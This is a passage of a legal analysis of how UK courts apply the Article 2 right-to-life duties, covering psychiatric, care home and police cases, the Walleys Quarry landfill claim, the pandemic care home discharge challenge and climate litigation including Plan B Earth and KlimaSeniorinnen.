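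A family that wins at the arguable stage has therefore shown much less than a claimant who wins damages. But a family that loses at that stage would almost certainly have failed in a damages claim on the same facts. The Court of Appeal's and Supreme Court's statements in these cases about the scope of the operational duty also apply to damages claims.

### Morahan and Maguire: a duty against which risk?

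Tanya Morahan, 34, had schizophrenia and a history of using cocaine. In June 2018 her doctors in west London ended her detention, and she stayed in their rehabilitation unit as a voluntary patient. A few days later she failed to return from leave, and rang the next morning to say she had got drunk and gone to Munich. She came back and tested negative for drugs and alcohol. On 3 July she said she was going to tidy her flat. Her landlord and the police found her dead there on 9 July, poisoned by cocaine and morphine.

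The trust had rated her at "high risk" through substance misuse in its notes, and a pharmacologist told the Court of Appeal that she had been at high risk of a drug-related death. The judges still refused the family an Article 2 inquest. She had no history of overdose, and her tests had been clear throughout her leave. They accepted that she had been at risk, even high risk, of dying by accident "at some stage" if she went back to drugs, but said that "real and immediate risk" is "much more specific" than that.

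The Court of Appeal also held that the operational duty covers particular risks, so a hospital that must protect a patient from suicide need not protect her from every other cause of death. The family had argued that the death of any voluntary psychiatric patient required an Article 2 inquest, even if the patient had been run over by a car. The court thought that accepting this would take it further than Strasbourg had gone. It followed a recent Supreme Court decision, *R (AB) v Secretary of State for Justice*, under which a UK court may develop a Convention right only where settled Strasbourg case law "leads compellingly" to the new result. Lord Brown had been less demanding in *Rabone*. 39 Essex Chambers' *(Morahan) v His Majesty's Assistant Coroner for West London* (2022) says the court had "again rejected attempts to expand the reach of Rabone".

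*Morahan* is hard to reconcile with *Traylor*, decided eight months earlier. Both patients would be in danger, or dangerous, only if they gave up something that was keeping them well, and nobody could say when that might happen. The best distinction is in their records. Mr Traylor had said for months that he wanted to stop his medication, and the trust had recorded that somebody might die, whereas Miss Morahan's notes mentioned damage to her health but not death. If the two cases conflict, other courts must follow *Morahan* because it comes from the Court of Appeal.

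In *Maguire* (2023) the Supreme Court applied the same approach to a woman who was not free to leave her care home. Jackie Maguire had Down's syndrome and lived there under an official authorisation to restrict her liberty. She had been having stomach pains and collapses for some weeks. On 21 February 2017 she had fits but refused to get into the ambulance. A GP advised the paramedics by phone that she should go to hospital but was not ill enough to take by force. She collapsed again the next morning and died in hospital of pneumonia and a perforated ulcer.

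Detention was Lord Dyson's standard example of the state taking responsibility for someone, but Jackie's detention was not enough for her mother's claim to succeed. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the state does not assume responsibility for every aspect of the physical health of a person it places in a care home. The home stood in for Jackie's family, so its job was to get her the same healthcare as anyone else, and the staff had tried to do that. The paramedics and doctors were not on notice that her life was in danger, and they had reasonably decided against using force. The justices thought a breach of the operational duty was not arguable.

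The judges also rejected the argument under the framework duty. They said that in healthcare this duty operates at a high level, is relatively easy to satisfy, and will be breached only in rare cases. Individual lapses did not show that the home's systems were inadequate.

### Three police cases from 2025

In April 2023 Joseph Farley was sitting on the roof of a car park on Merseyside, talking angrily and crying. Police officers persuaded him to come down. He told them that he heard voices and was just getting things off his chest, and they let him go. About 25 minutes later he jumped from the fourteenth floor of another car park. After its own investigation, the force criticised the officers for not running basic checks or calling an available mental health team.

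The coroner decided that Article 2 did not apply, and Mr Farley's next of kin challenged that decision in *Ferguson*. UK Human Rights Blog's *Coronial investigation of the Police after suicide* (2025) reports that Mrs Justice Hill ruled for the next of kin. She assessed the risk of suicide as "at least 5%" and therefore treated it as substantial, which suggests that the lowest figure in *Rabone* is becoming a benchmark. She also found it arguable that the police had assumed responsibility for Mr Farley by coaxing him off the roof, and that they ought to have known how much danger he was in. She did not decide that they had breached the duty.

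Ronald Robinson's mother lost a similar challenge. In March 2021, two officers in Blackpool stopped Mr Robinson in a car that had been reported stolen. He put a package in his mouth, and it blocked his airway. The officers, who thought he had swallowed drugs, called an ambulance and tried to resuscitate him, but only a paramedic had the instruments to remove the package. Mr Justice Kerr (2025), in *Robinson, R (On the Application Of) v HM Assistant Coroner for Blackpool*, held that even if the operational duty arose, the officers had not arguably breached it. Starting resuscitation a few minutes earlier would probably not have saved him.

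Kerr also describes a 2012 case, decided some months after *Rabone*, about a 14-year-old boy who died of a methadone overdose. The High Court accepted Kent County Council's argument that it had owed him no operational duty, because the immediate risk had been of harm rather than death. Casemine, a legal database, summarises a comparable decision about a detained man who was withdrawing from alcohol. He was at risk of seizures and serious injury, but the evidence did not establish a present and continuing risk to his life.

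The third police case, *Rizvi*, concerns a killing in 2003. Sabina Rizvi had collected her boyfriend, Mark Williams, from Bexleyheath police station, where officers had questioned him about stealing a car from a local criminal, Paul Asbury. As they drove away, two gunmen shot at the car, killing her and badly wounding him. A court later convicted Asbury of arranging the attack. At the inquest in 2024, the coroner divided the Article 2 question into separate factual ones. Albion Chambers' *Article 2 in inquests* lists these, and they include whether Miss Rizvi's life was at risk and whether that risk was real and immediate.

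According to Solicitors Journal's *Rizvi v HM Assistant Coroner for South London*, the coroner thought there was enough evidence of a real and immediate risk, but not enough that the police knew or ought to have known of it, or that there was anything they could reasonably have done. She therefore did not let the jury consider whether the police were at fault. Mrs Rizvi applied for judicial review three months late, and in November 2025 Mr Justice Foxton refused permission because of the delay and because her arguments were too weak. UK Human Rights Blog's *R (Bhupinder Iffat Rizvi) v HM Assistant Coroner for South London* (2025) says that lawyers cannot normally cite permission rulings as authority.

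### How judges now word the test

Judges still call the threshold high. Mr Justice Foxton said that courts had often described it as "high" or "very high", and cited paragraph 36 of *Rabone* among his authorities. In paragraph 37 of that case, Lord Dyson wrote that such descriptions do not help to explain the test. The coroner in *Robinson* directed himself that an immediate risk is present and continuing but need not be imminent, and that the test is stringent "with a very high threshold". Mr Justice Kerr found no fault with this self-direction.

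Later courts describe "real" less consistently. Mrs Justice Hill required a significant or substantial risk. In *Traylor* the risk only had to be more than fanciful, and the coroner in *Robinson* said it must not be "fanciful or trivial". The chair of the Omagh bombing inquiry used almost the same words. A claimant whose evidence shows a risk of, say, 1 per cent would rely on the looser wording, and the authority would rely on Lord Dyson's definition. None of these cases required a judge to choose between the two definitions.

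### Which element defeats claims

| Decision | What the court had to decide | Result | What defeated the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kent* (2012) | Whether a breach was arguable | Failed | Risk: it was of harm, not death |
| *Sarjantson* (2013) | Whether the claim could go to trial | Succeeded | – |
| *Traylor* (2022) | Liability, after a trial | Failed | Reasonable steps |
| *Morahan* (2022) | Whether a breach was arguable | Failed | Risk and scope of duty |
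| *Maguire* (2023) | Whether a breach was arguable | Failed | Scope of duty for the care home; knowledge and reasonable steps for the health staff |
| *Robinson* (2025) | Whether a breach was arguable | Failed | Reasonable steps |
| *Ferguson* (2025) | Whether a breach was arguable | Succeeded | – |
| *Rizvi* (2025) | Whether there was enough evidence for a jury | Failed | Knowledge and reasonable steps |

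Reasonable steps played a part in the failure of four of the six unsuccessful claims, more than any other element. None of the six failed because death was still months away or because an expert's percentage was too low. *Morahan* comes closest, but the judges objected that the danger was vague and depended on her taking drugs again.

These eight decisions are not a representative sample. Public authorities probably settle many of the claims they expect to lose, as the trust did with the Rabones' negligence claim, and a dispute over an inquest reaches the High Court only if somebody challenges the coroner's decision. The table is therefore better evidence of how authorities defend these claims than of how often claimants succeed.

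*Rabone* made it easier to prove that a known danger was real and immediate, and *Sarjantson* and *Traylor* extended this to victims nobody had singled out and to harm that was months away. Authorities have responded by contesting the other elements, arguing that they were guarding against a different risk, that nobody had told them of a danger to life, or that they did what they reasonably could. The best evidence against the first two arguments is the authority's own written record that somebody might die, such as the one the trust in *Traylor* had made.

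Such a document does not answer the third argument. Dr Meagher and Dr Pisaca both knew that their patient's illness could lead to a death, and both agreed to what the patient wanted. The hospital in *Rabone* lost because it could lawfully have kept Melanie on the ward, but the trust in *Traylor* won because it had no lawful way to make Mr Traylor continue his injections.

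## Claims over public hazards: a landfill site and care homes in the pandemic

Unlike Marc Traylor's doctors, who were managing one man's illness, regulators and ministers manage hazards that could kill any of a great many people, and they seldom know which. The European Court of Human Rights applied the operational duty to such a hazard in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), which concerned a Turkish rubbish tip. UK claimants have since relied on that judgment over landfill gas and over deaths in care homes during the pandemic. They lost under Article 2 both times, but the care home claimants won part of their case on a ground that does not depend on the Convention.

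### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

Four district councils had shared a rubbish tip at Ümraniye, in Istanbul, since the 1970s, under the authority of the city council. People built a slum around it without permission, and Maşallah Öneryıldız lived there with 12 close relatives. An expert report of 7 May 1991 warned the authorities about missing precautions at the tip, according to Housing Rights Watch's *ÖNERYILDIZ v. TURQUIE (Application no. 48939/99)*. On 28 April 1993 methane exploded there and the refuse slid onto the houses. The accident killed 39 people, nine of them from Mr Öneryıldız's family, according to Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*.

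The Strasbourg judges held that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to people living near the tip. The explosion came nearly two years after the report. The ruling fits Lord Dyson's later definition of "immediate", because the danger was present throughout that time, though nobody could have said when the gas would explode.

The claim was stronger because the danger came from one known, fixed place. Officials could identify who was at risk by where they lived, and could deal with the danger at its source instead of protecting each household separately. The judges also thought the duty applied "especially as" the authorities had set up the site and authorised its operation.

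In *Budayeva v Russia*, the Strasbourg court later applied the duty to mudslides that hit the town of Tyrnauz after officials had repeatedly ignored warnings. The judges gave states more latitude over natural disasters than over dangerous human activities. For dangerous activities, they held that the framework duty requires rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision that suit the particular danger.

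### A child living beside a landfill

Walleys Quarry, in Silverdale, Staffordshire, is a landfill site run privately under a permit from the Environment Agency. From late 2020 residents complained of a smell of rotten eggs. It came from hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas that forms when gypsum from plasterboard breaks down among biodegradable waste. The agency received about 45,000 complaints about the site in a few months of 2021, more than it received about all the country's other landfill sites combined.

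Mathew Richards, who was five, lived about 400 metres away. He had been born 14 weeks early with fragile lungs and needed extra oxygen for well over a year. His chest stayed healthy for a long period during lockdown but became much worse in early 2021. His consultant, Dr Ian Sinha, thought that the gas was inflaming his airways. Dr Sinha said that Mathew had three to five years in which his lungs could still recover, and that he needed clean air above all for this to happen. Without it, Dr Sinha said, he was at risk of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and an early death as an adult.

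Mathew's lawyers sued the agency under Article 2 and Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life and the home. In *Mathew Richards, R (on the application of) v The Environment Agency*, Mr Justice Fordham (2021) heard Dr Sinha and Professor Sir Colin Berry, a toxicologist whom the landfill company had instructed, give evidence together. They agreed that Mathew was at risk of the disease if his lungs did not recover. But Professor Berry saw no basis for linking his illness to the gas, and said the official guideline levels were merely precautionary. The judge rejected that view, as well as Dr Sinha's opinion that no level of the gas was safe, but accepted that the gas was significantly impairing Mathew's health.

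He found a real and immediate risk to life, because there was a substantial and significant risk that the gas would shorten Mathew's life by causing the disease. The death might be decades away, but the risk was present and continuing because Mathew was exposed to the gas every day, which reduced the time he had left to recover. No other UK decision described here has found an "immediate" risk with the death so far off. The agency did not appeal against the finding, so the Court of Appeal took it as given without deciding whether it was right.

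### What the High Court declared

Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, had been assessing the gas for the regulator. Its readings exceeded a World Health Organization odour guideline (5 parts per billion over half an hour) 6 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the monitoring station, but did not exceed the level it considered acceptable for exposure of two weeks to a year. For lifetime exposure, its first three reports mentioned two possible limits, 7 and 1 parts per billion, and made no recommendations. The fourth report, published on 5 August 2021, used only the stricter limit and recommended taking all measures to bring the gas below it.

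The hearing began 13 days later. Fordham declared that the agency must carry out the advice in the fourth report to comply with its legal obligations, though he did not find that it was breaking the law. It had to meet the odour guideline as early as possible, and get daily concentrations below 1 part per billion from January 2022. The agency could choose the measures, but they had to work. He thought that courts as well as public authorities had to "step up" while the danger was still there, and he distinguished caution from "abdication".

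Hodge Jones & Allen's *Human Rights and Environmental Pollution* notes that some commentators took this declaration as a finding that the agency had breached Mathew's rights. The mistake is understandable, because declaring what an authority must do to obey the law suggests that the authority is not yet doing it.

### Why the Court of Appeal set the declaration aside

The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision. Lord Justice Lewis (2022), who gave the main judgment, said that a court's task under the Human Rights Act is to decide whether an authority has acted unlawfully or is proposing to. Fordham had instead chosen the acceptable level of gas and the deadline, and had turned Public Health England's advice into a legally binding standard. The European Court of Human Rights leaves the choice of measures to the state. Fordham had acknowledged that principle, but Lewis thought he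 had then chosen the measures himself.

Lewis also thought Fordham had misread *Fadeyeva v Russia*, a case about a steel plant whose emissions exceeded Russia's own legal limits. The Russian government had relied on studies it never produced, so the Strasbourg judges drew an adverse inference and found a breach. The Environment Agency, by contrast, had produced the landfill permit, its monitoring data, the health advice and detailed statements about what it was doing, so a court could not infer that it was doing nothing.

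Finally, section 8 of the Act allows a remedy for an act, or a proposed act, that the court finds unlawful, and Fordham had found no such act. Lewis accepted that courts can sometimes give an advisory declaration on what the law requires. But nobody had asked for one, and he thought it would be poorly suited to a technical problem on which data and advice were still coming in.

Mathew's lawyers argued that the Court of Appeal should find a breach itself. The court refused, because the agency had acted. By the hearing, the company had capped parts of the site and more than 50 other points where gas was escaping, and had sunk at least 13 new wells to extract it. The agency had set up monitoring stations and demanded a new plan for managing the gas. It had considered suspending or revoking the permit, but decided that neither would stop the gas coming from waste already in the ground. It had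 also sent Dr Sinha's reports to Public Health England, which did not change its assessment of the risk. The agency's evidence was due by noon on the day after the fourth report came out.

Sir Keith Lindblom, who sat with Lewis, suggested that the claim was "at best" premature. Timing is difficult for anyone who sues before a death. If a claimant goes to court soon after a warning, the authority can reasonably answer that it is still studying the advice, but waiting may lose the chance to prevent the harm, and Mathew had only a few years. The court did not say how long a regulator may keep a danger under review. Its reasoning suggests that Mathew's case would have been much stronger a year later if the gas had stayed above the recommended level and the agency had done nothing more. Cedrec's *Environment Agency faces legal challenge over landfill pollution and child health risks* (2025) describes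 a further case over the site, again under Articles 2 and 8.

Official advice still matters after the decision. Fordham pointed out that the authorities in *Öneryıldız* had resisted the recommendations they received, and lost the case. A regulator need not adopt its advisers' figures as law, but it would struggle to show due diligence if it ignored them.

### Hospital discharges in spring 2020

About 20,000 care home residents in England died of COVID-19 in the first wave. They included Michael Gibson, who died on 3 April 2020, and Donald Harris, who died on 1 May. Their daughters, Cathy Gardner and Fay Harris, brought a judicial review against the Health Secretary, Public Health England and NHS England. The daughters asked the court to declare that the policies on care homes had been unlawful, and did not ask for compensation.

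Their main complaint was that the government had moved hospital patients into care homes without testing or isolating them. Whether that was unlawful depended largely on what ministers and officials knew about people who spread the virus without having symptoms. Lord Justice Bean and Mr Justice Garnham (2022) set out the history in detail:

| Date in 2020 | Evidence and advice | Policy |
|---|---|---|
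| 28 January | SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, saw limited evidence of spread without symptoms, but early signs of some. | – |
| 24–25 February | Public Health England thought infection without symptoms was well documented, but had very little evidence that such people infected others. | Guidance said that care home residents were very unlikely to become infected. |
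| 8–13 March | A study attributed about half of transmission in Singapore and Tianjin to people who did not yet have symptoms. The chief scientific adviser said on the radio that some spread without symptoms looked "quite likely". | Care homes should ask unwell visitors to stay away. Staff needed no extra protective equipment if nobody had symptoms. |
| 17–19 March | – | Hospitals should discharge patients quickly. There was no general requirement to test or isolate them. |
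| 20–24 March | An expert group on new viruses found the reports of such spread unconvincing. Public Health England thought the data inadequate to show that it was a major factor. | – |
| 26–28 March | A Public Health England director told MPs that people could in theory pass on the virus before they had symptoms. The care minister raised concerns about discharging infected patients into care homes. | – |
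| 2 April | Public Health England concluded that some spread without symptoms was happening, on an uncertain scale. The World Health Organization said there were no documented cases. | Care homes should treat new residents without symptoms as normal, and did not need a negative test. |
| 13–15 April | Ministers recognised a growing scientific consensus that people without symptoms could spread the virus. | Hospitals should test everyone they discharged to a care home. New residents should spend 14 days in isolation. |

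The court had to work mainly from documents like these, because other judges had refused to let the claimants cross-examine the government's witnesses, and Bean and Garnham excluded most of the opinion evidence. Judges hear no witnesses in most judicial reviews, although Fordham had been able to question two experts about Mathew's lungs.

### Why the Article 2 claim failed

The claimants' barrister, Jason Coppel, argued that residents faced a real and immediate risk under *Rabone*. He cited the 5 to 20 per cent risk in that case and put the death rate among infected residents at 30 per cent. He claimed the duty only for care home residents, not for the whole population, because he said residents were exceptionally vulnerable, could not in practice leave, lived in a heavily regulated sector, and had been endangered by the discharge policy itself.

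The government replied that regulating care homes did not amount to controlling the people who lived in them. About 97 per cent of the homes were outside the public sector, and ministers had no power to make them admit anyone.

Bean and Garnham dismissed the claim. They held that a real and immediate risk was not enough to create the operational duty, and that the government did not owe it to "as broad and undefined a sector of the population" as care home residents. They did not decide that the risk was too small or too remote. No Strasbourg decision had extended the duty that far, and they gravely doubted that one would. They wrote that UK courts should keep pace with Strasbourg but "not run past it".

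The judges distinguished *Öneryıldız*, *Budayeva* and similar cases on two grounds. The people at risk had lived in a particular place, usually a small one, and the authorities had failed for a long time to take any effective steps despite ample notice. Neither ground is entirely satisfactory. The judges admitted that one of the cases, about packs of stray dogs, concerned the whole of Bucharest, though it was decided under Article 8. A long failure to act looks more like a reason for finding a breach than a condition for owing the duty.

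"Undefined" is also unconvincing, since officials could surely have found the residents of registered care homes more easily than the people in an unauthorised slum. "Broad" is fairer, because the virus threatened residents all over England and, if the duty had applied, courts might have had to review almost every decision about their care.

The judges accepted that the state may owe a duty to people outside its care where authorities become aware of a dangerous situation involving "a specific threat to life" from violence, a man-made hazard or a natural one. They did not need to consider whether a duty in this case would have been too burdensome, or whether the discharge policy had made the danger worse. This was a High Court decision, so the Court of Appeal could take a different view.

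The claim under the framework duty was even less successful. The judges thought there was no arguable breach, because nothing was wrong with the government's system for issuing guidance. The claimants were really objecting to the content of the guidance.

### Irrationality

The claimants also relied on ordinary public law, under which a court can hold a government decision unlawful if it was irrational, meaning outside the range of reasonable decisions given what the government knew at the time. A decision may be irrational because the minister ignored something obviously relevant. The claimant does not need to show an operational duty or a real and immediate risk to anyone's life.

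The government's barrister, Sir James Eadie, said that if the Article 2 claim failed, public law could hardly "come galloping to the rescue" on the same facts. The public law claim succeeded to a limited extent.

Most of the complaints failed here too. The judges thought it lawful to empty hospital beds quickly, because experts had warned that the NHS might be overwhelmed and ministers could not wait to see whether they were too cautious. They called the argument for testing every patient in March "hopeless", since there were only 5,000 tests a day on 18 March and 10,000 on 27 March. They also found that the government did not have to ban all visitors on 13 March or inspect each home before sending it patients.

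The government had an option short of putting every patient in a quarantine centre. It could have advised care homes to keep new residents without symptoms apart from the others for 14 days, so far as practicable, unless they had tested negative. The judges held that it was irrational to leave this advice out of the March discharge policy and the April guidance. They found no evidence that the Health Secretary, or anyone advising him, had considered the risk that patients without symptoms posed to other residents.

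Sir James had argued that the scientific papers were mostly based on modelling and proved little about the real world. Bean and Garnham agreed that there was no proof in mid-March, but said modelling was a valid tool, which the government had itself used to predict that hospitals would run out of room. Inconclusive evidence still carried some weight, and ministers had to consider "the very serious consequences" of such spread as well as its likelihood. This is probably the most useful part of the judgment for claims about an uncertain but very grave danger.

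The government's lawyers offered reasons for not giving the advice, such as that isolation might disorientate residents with dementia or worsen staff shortages. The judges found these reasons unconvincing, and there was no evidence that anyone had considered them at the time. Courts normally defer to a minister who has made a difficult judgement on expert advice, but here there was no such judgement to defer to.

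The claimants' success was narrow. The judges found fault with one omission from two documents, cleared NHS England, and did not decide whether the missing guidance would have saved either man. If the Health Secretary had taken advice on the danger, weighed it and still left the guidance out, the decision would have been much harder to challenge. In *Dolan* (2020), a challenge to the first lockdown, the Court of Appeal refused to accept that a court could intervene on the ground of irrationality. Ministers had taken expert advice, and the judges regarded the balance ministers struck as a political judgement for which they were accountable to Parliament.

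## Claims over climate change: a future danger to everyone

The care home residents in the pandemic case were a large group, but officials could have listed them. Climate change may harm anyone in the country, and many of the deaths it causes will come years or decades after the decisions claimants complain about. UK claimants have brought two Convention claims over climate change in the High Court and lost both, the first after being refused permission for a full hearing. Between the two, the Strasbourg court ruled against Switzerland in a climate case, which changed part of the law but did not remove the claimants' main difficulty.

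### What Plan B Earth asked for

In 2021 the climate justice charity Plan B Earth sought a judicial review of the government's climate policies, together with Tim Crosland and three young British citizens, Adetola Onamade, Jerry Amokwandoh and Marina Tricks. They had no lawyers, so Crosland presented most of the argument.

The claimants complained that the government had failed to bring UK emissions into line with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty that aims to hold global warming well below 2°C and, if possible, to 1.5°C. They also said it had failed to prepare the country for the effects of warming, to bring the financial sector into line with the same limit, or to set up a scheme to compensate people who suffer loss. They wanted the court to declare a breach of their Convention rights and order the government to urgently create a legal framework sufficient to meet its climate commitments.

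Much of their evidence came from the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that advises the government under the Climate Change Act 2008. In 2020 the committee had reported that UK plans "failed to prepare for even the minimum climate risks faced".

Crosland based the Article 2 claim on the framework duty, pointing out that this duty did not require him to prove a real and immediate risk to an individual (paragraph 41 of the judgment). He said the court should ask only whether there was a danger to life serious enough to need a practical and effective framework against it.

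He had good reason to choose this route. Warming raises the number of deaths across a population, but a healthy person in her twenties would struggle to prove a substantial risk that it will kill her in particular, or to say what officials should have done for her. Crosland also had a clever answer to the argument that the government was complying with the 2008 Act. He said that if the present situation was lawful under the Act, then the Act was not an effective framework.

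Mr Justice Cavanagh first considered the application on paper and refused permission, partly because the evidence did not show an immediate risk to any claimant's life. The claimants then asked for a hearing, which took place in November 2021.

### Why they did not get permission

In *Plan B. Earth (R on the application of) v The Prime Minister* (2021), Mr Justice Bourne refused permission in the High Court on every ground. He wrote at paragraph 48 that the "insuperable problem" with the Article 2 claim was that a framework already existed. The 2008 Act sets a target of net zero emissions by 2050, requires a carbon budget for each five-year period until then, and requires the committee to report on progress. The policies under the Act were also changing, and between the start of the claim and the hearing the government had published a net zero strategy that the committee called a "credible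 package". Bourne thought the committee's criticisms showed the Act was working as Parliament had intended.

That is a good answer to a claim that there is no framework, but Crosland complained that the framework did not work, and the official adviser's repeated warnings are at least some evidence for that. Bourne did not try to assess how much danger the government's policies left. He said at paragraphs 50 and 51 that these were complex economic and social measures, on which the courts generally accept the judgment of ministers and Parliament unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation". A judge, he said, could not acquire the expertise to assess such measures and would have to depend on whichever extracts each side chose to quote from a worldwide debate. He concluded at paragraph 54 that the Act provided for a political debate with democratic consequences, and that the courts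 should let it operate.

The point about expertise is fair, although judges do sometimes work through conflicting scientific advice. They did so the following year in the care home case, but there they were deciding whether the Health Secretary had considered a particular danger, whereas Plan B Earth wanted a judge to decide whether climate policy as a whole was good enough.

The claimants' use of the Paris Agreement caused a separate problem. UK courts cannot rule on whether the government has broken a treaty that Parliament has not made part of UK law. Crosland said he was citing the agreement only as evidence that warming above 1.5°C threatens life. Bourne replied at paragraph 53 that the claimants were using the temperature limit as their test for compliance with Article 2, so in effect they wanted the court to enforce the treaty. This is awkward for claimants, who would struggle to say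 what an adequate policy would be without some agreed figure. But Bourne's decision did not depend on this point, because he thought the claim went beyond the court's competence in any case.

At paragraph 78 he added that he was not convinced any of the claimants could arguably be a victim. The charity clearly could not, and he did not think "a generalised future risk of harm to the global community" was arguably sufficient under Article 2 for the four individuals. He gave this only as an alternative ground and hardly explained it.

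Bourne left open whether a challenge like *Urgenda*, which Crosland had cited, could succeed in England. In that case, the Dutch Supreme Court required the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Bourne noted that the Dutch government had been aiming for 30 per cent, then lowered its target to 20 per cent without explaining why that was responsible when other countries broadly supported 25 to 40 per cent. In a similar English case, a judge could at least ask the government why it abandoned its own standard, without having to work out what the standard should be.

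In July 2022 the claimants complained to Strasbourg, and Plan B (2022) asked the court to give the case priority. According to Plan B's *European Court of Human Rights rules climate case against British Government inadmissible*, three judges rejected the case, saying only that it "did not disclose any appearance of a violation".

### Who is a victim when everyone is at risk?

On 9 April 2024 the Grand Chamber, the most authoritative panel of the European Court of Human Rights, decided a complaint by four older Swiss women and an association, Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz. The association had more than 2,000 members, all women, with an average age of 73. The applicants said that Switzerland was doing too little to limit climate change and that heatwaves endangered them. The court's *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024) records that the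 judges found a breach of Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, by sixteen votes to one, and unanimously found a breach of the right of access to a court. Only the association won, because the court held that the four women did not qualify as victims.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) begins with the ordinary rule that people who fear a future breach can be victims only in highly exceptional circumstances. They must produce "reasonable and convincing evidence" that a breach affecting them personally is likely. Suspicion or conjecture is not enough. The same rule limits UK claimants who rely on the words "would be" a victim in section 7 of the Human Rights Act.

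In some earlier cases, the court had accepted complaints from anyone in a class of people whom a law might directly affect. The judges said at paragraph 485 that this would not work for climate change, because the class would include virtually everybody. The Convention does not allow a person to sue on behalf of the public at large, and the judges worried that a generous definition of "victim" would make the courts a means of changing general policy. But if the definition was too narrow, even obvious failures by a government might never reach a court.

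At paragraph 487, the judges required two things of an individual claimant. The claimant must be intensely exposed to the harmful effects of climate change, and there must be a pressing need to protect that particular person because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate. The judges called this threshold "especially high". To apply it, a court considers how probable and distant the effects are, how badly they would affect the claimant, whether the danger is local or general, and how vulnerable the claimant is. The four women had shown that heatwaves affected their quality of life, but not that their exposure was intense enough to create a pressing need for individual protection.

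No individual has yet met the test, according to Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026). The judges have repeatedly remarked on missing or inadequate medical evidence. In *Greenpeace Nordic v Norway* (2025), young people said that climate change had affected their mental health and life choices. The judges found that these effects did not go beyond what any young person in Norway who was aware of climate change might experience. In *Engels v Germany* (2025), they asked whether the applicants could avoid the harm by taking reasonable steps themselves. One critic says this approach may shift the burden from the state to the individual.

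The judges made it easier for associations than for individuals to bring climate cases. An association can bring one if it is lawfully established, exists to defend the human rights of its members or of others whom climate change affects, and is genuinely qualified to represent them. It does not have to show that any of those people would pass the individual test. The judges reasoned that climate cases are expensive and complicated, and that the people who will suffer most have little political influence now.

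A UK association may not be able to use this rule in UK courts, because the Strasbourg judges distinguished between being a victim and having standing to represent other people, and section 7 mentions only victims. The campaign group Friends of the Earth originally argued in its High Court case that it met the new conditions, but it dropped the argument at the hearing, so the judge did not decide the point.

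### What a framework must contain

The Swiss case is more helpful to claimants on the framework duty. The judges held that a state must adopt rules capable of mitigating climate change and apply them effectively. They gave governments a wide margin of appreciation in choosing the means, such as taxes or building standards, but a reduced one in setting the aims, because the threat was grave and states broadly agreed on what was at stake. A state should have a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality, intermediate targets, evidence that it is meeting them, and a procedure for keeping them up to date. Switzerland had missed its 2020 target, which was itself inadequate. It had no carbon budget, and nothing in its law covered the years from 2025 to 2030.

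The Strasbourg judges looked at whether Switzerland had met its own target, whereas Bourne had largely been satisfied that a system existed. They also used the international consensus on emissions to decide how much freedom a government should have, while he had treated reliance on the Paris Agreement as an obstacle. Anyone bringing the Plan B Earth claim today would therefore have a better answer to some of his reasoning. But the UK already has most of what Switzerland lacked, including carbon budgets.

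The judges found the breach under Article 8 and did not decide whether Article 2 applied. Their comments on Article 2 only partly help claimants who want to avoid having to prove a real and immediate risk. At paragraph 511 they said that Article 2 applies to a complaint about a dangerous activity only if there is a "real and imminent" risk to life. "Real" means that the threat is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable. "Imminent" involves closeness in both place and time.

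In *Rabone*, the Supreme Court had rejected "imminent" as a definition of "immediate". But that case concerned when officials must step in to protect a particular person, while the Strasbourg judges were deciding when someone who is still alive can rely on Article 2 at all. Even so, a government lawyer could now argue that the framework duty also requires a living claimant to prove that the risk to life is close in time, which would remove much of the advantage Crosland saw in that duty.

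The judges softened the requirement for climate change because its effects may become irreversible. They said that a serious risk of a significant decline in a person's life expectancy should be enough for Article 2 to apply, if that person qualifies as a victim. Mr Justice Fordham had reasoned similarly about Mathew Richards and the landfill gas. It is doubtful whether many people could benefit. *Climate change*, by the European Court of Human Rights and the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, reports that the judges in *Fliegenschnee v Austria* (2025) questioned whether the alleged failures were life-threatening enough for Article 2, and considered only Article 8.

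The same decision limits what a claimant can ask for. The applicants wanted Austria to ban the sale of fossil fuels, and the judges held that Article 8 does not guarantee a particular measure of the applicant's choice. *Greenpeace Nordic* is more promising for claimants. The judges there held that a state must assess the effects of an activity that could cause serious climate harm before authorising it, and must do so adequately, in good time, in good faith and on the best available science. A failure to assess a danger is usually easier to prove than a failure to control it, though the judges found that Norway's system met the standard.

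### Two men and an adaptation plan

Friends of the Earth brought its case with two people whose circumstances were much more specific than those of the Plan B Earth claimants. Kevin Jordan lived on the eroding Norfolk coast at Hemsby. Storm damage forced him out of his home in November 2023, and a week later the council demolished it and rehoused him. Doug Paulley uses a wheelchair, lives in a care home and has health conditions that make extreme heat particularly dangerous. He had paid for air conditioning in his own room, but the shared rooms had none, so he could not socialise in hot weather and his mental health suffered.

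They challenged the government's third National Adaptation Programme, published in July 2023 under section 58 of the 2008 Act. That section requires ministers to set out their objectives for adapting to climate change and their policies for meeting them. The programme covered 61 risks and opportunities, but many of its goals were general. The goal for places like Hemsby was to improve the nation's resilience to flooding and coastal erosion. In March 2024 the Climate Change Committee said the programme "falls far short of what is needed".

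The claimants' barrister, David Wolfe, relied on the Swiss ruling in two ways. He argued that the courts should read "objectives" in section 58 to mean specific and measurable objectives, because the Convention now required governments to set proper climate aims and gave them little latitude in doing so. He also argued that the programme's defects directly breached the two men's rights, including the right to life.

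In the High Court's *Friends of the Earth & Ors v Secretary of State* (2024), Mr Justice Chamberlain rejected both arguments. He accepted that the Swiss case was a significant development, but it had mainly concerned cutting emissions. The UK already had a binding emissions target and a continuous series of carbon budgets, which its courts enforced with some rigour. In 2022 and 2024, Friends of the Earth had won rulings that two successive government plans for meeting the budgets were unlawful. It won those cases under the 2008 Act, without needing the Convention.

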